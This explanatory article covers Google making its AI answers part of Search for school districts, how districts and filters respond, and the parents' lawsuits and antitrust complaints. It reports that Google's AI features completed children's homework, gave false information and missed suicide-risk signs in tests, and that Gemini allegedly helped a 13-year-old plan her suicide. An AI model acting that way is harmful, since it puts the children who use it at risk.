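The new default could surprise some districts, because students will lose Google Search in the middle of the school year if nobody changes the settings. *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026) describes the control as an on/off switch that schools will soon have to make a decision about. Even a district with no AI policy will have to make that decision.

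### What can a district choose?

*A big fight over a little box of text* (Altavena, 2026) gives the example of a search for "mitochondria", the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Google's AI Overview shows a diagram and a short list of their functions, citing Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica. The table shows what a student would see on a school account under each option.

| District's choice | Result of searching for "mitochondria" | Gemini chatbot |
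|---|---|---|
| Turn on Search and Gemini | AI Overview above the usual links, with AI Mode available | Yes |
| Turn on Search only | The same | No |
| Turn on Search only and add another company's filter | Links without the AI Overview, while the filter works | No |
| Turn on neither, or do nothing | A message that Search isn't available | No |

According to Rojas, Google's education chief said the message in the last case will come from the student's school. Some families will probably conclude that the school removed Search, when it only declined to accept AI.

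With the second option, a school board might turn Gemini off and believe it had removed Google's generative AI, while AI answers still appeared at the top of every student's search results.

#### Guided Learning

Google is also changing Search so that it is less likely to do students' homework for them. When its systems recognise some kinds of homework question, a feature called Guided Learning will take the student through the topic step by step. A student who pastes in a physics problem or asks for help with a book report will see prompts to think it through before getting an answer. Google planned to start piloting the change in selected American schools in late November and to expand the pilot over the following months. Schools that have enabled Gemini are also getting Guided Learning in Google Classroom.

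This responds to a weakness in AI Overviews and AI Mode that the child-safety group Common Sense Media reported in July after testing them. *Google's AI Search is failing kids* describes more than 2,600 searches, run over six weeks from accounts set up for 11- and 15-year-olds. The AI features completed all 180 homework assignments in the tests, and Common Sense Media gave them its worst rating, "unacceptable risk". Google told Education Week that it could not replicate many of the results and that its own testing had produced better responses, Klein reported.

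Running the same 180 assignments through the new version would be a good test of Guided Learning. Guided Learning could still miss a homework question that a student phrases as ordinary curiosity. It is also not designed to fix the group's other complaints, which include false information and missed signs of suicide risk.

The evidence that Guided Learning helps students learn comes from settings that differ from an American child's use of search. In the Sierra Leone trial, teachers built whole lessons around it. Google has also reported early results from more than 300 University of Tokyo students who studied statistics for half a day. Students who used standard online resources improved by 5.3 percentage points, and those who also had Guided Learning improved by 8.1. This 2.8-point advantage among university students is weak evidence of how Guided Learning would affect a ten-year-old searching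 alone.

#### What would it cost to give up Google Search?

Google dominates classroom technology in the United States. Its Chromebook laptops are in about 80% of classrooms, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). Many students also write in Google Docs and hand in their work through Google Classroom. Google says Classroom has 150 million student and teacher users worldwide.

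Under the rule, a district can leave Search off and keep its Chromebooks, Docs and Classroom, although Mir says schools must either accept generative AI or "de-google". The district would have to find another search engine, check whether that engine shows AI answers of its own, make sure the district's filter works with it, and help teachers whose lessons have students "Google" something. The extra work would be a nuisance for a large district and harder to manage for one with a single technology director.

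Josh Golin, who runs Fairplay, thinks schools should welcome the chance to leave Google's search engine. He urged them to turn it off along with Google's AI, and to teach students to do research beyond searching and clicking. That could be good advice for a school with a librarian and time to plan, but most districts would have to make the change within a few months, halfway through the year.

### Why won't Google separate AI from Search?

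Google's stated reason is that "Search and AI are deeply integrated", as Phillips told the New York Times. This is partly true, because a search engine can use AI to interpret questions and rank websites as well as to write summaries, and removing all of it might make the product much worse. But most districts only want to hide the written summary and block the chatbot, which filter companies can already do from outside Google. Google would be more convincing if it explained what would break when a school removed only those two features.

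Tracy Pizzo, who worked at Google for more than a decade, suggested another possible explanation, a legal one, in NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026). Online publishers had sued Google under antitrust law, complaining that AI Overviews hurt their businesses. Their case relied on AI Overviews being a separate product from Search. By Pizzo's account, the judge decided that the two were a single product and dismissed the cases. An off switch for schools would be evidence that Google can separate them. Antitrust experts told NPR they were not entirely convinced by this theory but did not rule it out, and Google did not answer NPR's questions about it.

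Google also has a simpler commercial motive, because students who grow up with AI answers may keep using them as adults. Golin accused the company of using schools to develop "lifetime brand loyalty".

#### The charge of coercion

Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, accused Google of "using its search monopoly to coerce schools into adopting AI". New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani made nearly the same charge. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Google's chief executive demanding that the company reverse the decision. Lila Byock, the founder of Schools Beyond Screens, called the decision "bullying".

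Kelly Gonez, who chairs the Los Angeles school board's AI committee, connected Google's rule to the moratoriums. At a meeting on 13 November, she called it a cynical effort to "hold school districts hostage" and said the timing was "not coincidental" (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*).

Google's timing is weak evidence of retaliation. The company had refused to separate AI from Search before either city acted, and the outcry over Gemini in August gave it another reason to revise its school settings. There is a stronger case for the broader charge that Google is using its market power to impose AI on schools. A company with a smaller market share would risk losing schools if it attached an unwanted feature to a product they rely on, whereas Google can expect most of them to stay.

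Some of Google's allies in schools also disliked the decision. Hank Thiele, an Illinois superintendent who has worked with Google Classroom for almost two decades, told NPR that the "AI or nothing" approach might have badly damaged schools' trust in the company. His district isn't trying to keep AI out, but it is still working out how its high-school students should use it.

### How did districts respond?

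Los Angeles was the first large district to act. It had disabled AI Mode on students' school-issued devices at the start of the school year, according to Jack Kelanic, its chief information officer, but students could still see AI Overviews. In November it blocked those too, reportedly with another company's app. Teachers and other staff can still use both features.

The district made no formal announcement. Bridie Lee, a leader of Schools Beyond Screens in Los Angeles, says in PBS News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026) that the block surprised parents and students. Campaigners may be pleased with the result, but the district could also lift the block without announcing it.

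At a November committee meeting, Kelanic drew applause by saying that Los Angeles was not bound to Google's products if they no longer suited its priorities. The district has hidden two features of Google's search engine, but its students still use the search engine, so ABC News overstates the change when it describes Los Angeles as the largest district to "sideline" Google.

Parents in Chicago were protesting Google's policy by 9 November, according to *Chicago parents protest Google's AI school policy* (Eng, 2026). Reports then differed on whether the district had blocked anything. The headline of CBS News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools*, from 2 December, listed Chicago among districts that block generative AI.

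Chicago's block on AI Overviews was not yet in effect when that headline appeared. On 3 December, Ed Wagner, the district's chief information officer, told a board committee that his office would update its filters that night, test them over the next week and then apply them across the district, as Kelleher reported. On that schedule, the block would reach all schools around 10 December at the earliest. The headline may refer to Chicago's older block on unapproved AI products, which doesn't cover Google Search.

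Wagner also said Chicago had begun talking to other search providers, but he did not name any. ABC News reported that other districts were considering the same move. No large district is known to have replaced Google Search by early December. Talking to competitors requires little effort and may also be a way to pressure Google before the rule takes effect.

Fairfax County, Virginia, and Niles, Michigan, had already built their own tools to hide Google's AI answers, which shows that some districts wanted an AI-free search engine before Google's announcement. Larger districts have since made that demand harder for the company to ignore.

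### How do filters remove the summaries, and can Google stop them?

A filter that removes AI Overviews usually runs inside the student's browser. Suppose a seventh-grader searches for the causes of the First World War:

1. The browser sends the question to Google as usual.
2. Google sends back a page made up of separate blocks, such as the AI Overview, the links and perhaps some pictures.
3. The filter looks in the page's code for signs that mark the AI Overview.
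4. It hides or deletes that block, and the student sees the links.

AI Mode is easier to block because it works more like a separate page. A filter can stop that page from loading and hide the button that leads to it.

A filter does little for privacy, because Google still receives the question and may still generate the summary. If a change in the page's code breaks the filter, the summaries can come back without anyone at the district noticing. A technician would need to run a few test searches every week on different kinds of devices.

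Google could make filtering harder by changing the search page's code more often. It also makes the Chrome browser and the Chromebook's operating system, so it could restrict what filters may alter. Or it could use its terms of service to forbid schools from removing AI answers. Google does not appear to have threatened any of these steps. They would be risky, because schools use the same kind of software to block pornography and violent material, and because interfering with school filters would make the coercion charge much easier to prove.

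More likely, Los Angeles will have to turn on Search from early 2027, which means formally accepting Google's AI, and then pay another company to remove it. Altavena reports that software companies are already competing to sell districts such a workaround.

### The parents' lawsuit

On 1 December, parents from eight states filed a class action against Google in federal court in Marshall, Texas. They accuse Google of irreparably damaging students' education and well-being in pursuit of market share and profit, and of treating young Americans as "another market to corner".

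The parents want the court to order Google to "eliminate" Gemini from its education products, and they are not asking for money. Google replied that its tools support learning and are not meant to maximise screen time. It also said that schools control the technology in their classrooms and that it would review the claims.

The order would go much further than any district's moratorium. It would permanently remove Gemini from schools everywhere, including Miami-Dade County's high schools, whose leaders chose it and have built lessons around it. Parents in New York City who want a one-year pause would get the same ban as parents in Miami who like the free SAT practice.

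Google's new defaults may also help its defence. With Gemini off until a district turns it on, the company can argue that any harm results from the district's decision. The parents have a stronger reply about Search, because no district can refuse its AI without losing the whole product. Common Sense Media says a version of Gemini also produces the AI answers in Search, but it is unclear whether the order the parents want would cover those answers, because Search is not only an education product.

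The parents will probably also have to show that Gemini itself causes harm. In the Turkish mathematics trial, an ordinary chatbot harmed learning but a tutoring version did not. Google will presumably argue that Guided Learning resembles the tutoring version.

The day after Google's announcement, parents in North Carolina sued the company in a separate case, alleging that Gemini had helped their 13-year-old daughter plan her suicide on a school-issued Chromebook. The case concerns the chatbot's safeguards, and a court could rule for the family without deciding the broader question of whether AI belongs in schools.

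Neither lawsuit is likely to finish before Google's new settings take effect. Districts will have to choose their settings without knowing the results.

### The call for a federal investigation

Three Democrats in the House of Representatives, Pramila Jayapal, Becca Balint and Greg Casar, asked the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice to investigate Google for preventing schools from limiting students' access to AI. Both agencies enforce antitrust law, but they don't have to open a case in response to a letter from members of Congress.

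The lawmakers argue that Google is using its dominance in search to get ahead of the many other companies that sell AI tutoring to schools. If every search on a school laptop comes with a free tutor, a district has less reason to pay for a competitor's. The complaint resembles what antitrust lawyers call tying, or using control of one product to make customers take another.

Their argument is stronger for Search than for Google Classroom. They accuse Google in the letter of "forcing" Guided Learning into Classroom, but Google gives the feature only to schools that have already enabled Gemini. In Search, a district will have no official way to turn off the AI and still get the links.

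A tying case would also depend on whether the law treats Search and its AI summaries as two products or one, the same question that decided the publishers' lawsuits. Investigators could point to the filters, which give students a usable search page without the summaries. Google could reply that hiding part of a page does not make that part a second product.

The lawmakers also object that Google is still refining Guided Learning and is therefore treating students as "guinea pigs". The complaint is fair if schools receive Guided Learning without choosing it. But districts would find out whether any AI tutor works through careful pilots, so the lawmakers would do better to demand families' consent and published results.

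### Does blocking AI Overviews count as following New York and Los Angeles?

A district that only blocks AI Overviews has not followed New York City and Los Angeles, because it has removed one feature of Google Search without barring generative AI in general. Its students could still use a chatbot unless another rule or filter prevented it.

Chicago comes closer than most, since its high-school students already had little official access to a chatbot. But it still has approved AI software, such as Amira, and no rule barring students from using AI. Its block on AI Overviews is also weak evidence of the two cities' influence. Los Angeles had blocked them a few weeks earlier, but Google's announcement and the parents' protests are enough to explain why Chicago acted when it did.

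Blocking the summaries helps a district enforce a moratorium it already has. Los Angeles had told its students not to use generative AI, but Google kept showing them AI summaries until the November block. It is unclear whether New York City or Frederick County, Maryland, has also blocked them.

Seattle may be a more important case. NPR's article on Google says that Seattle Public Schools, like New York and Los Angeles, recently agreed to a ban on AI in the classroom. But the local coverage it links to, from 5 November, describes tighter access to YouTube, Minecraft and AI, which could be much narrower than a ban. If Seattle has barred generative AI through eighth grade or beyond, it would join Frederick as a district that adopted a comparable restriction after 2 September. If it still allows approved chatbots in those grades, it belongs with San Diego and the other districts that have tightened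 their rules without a ban.
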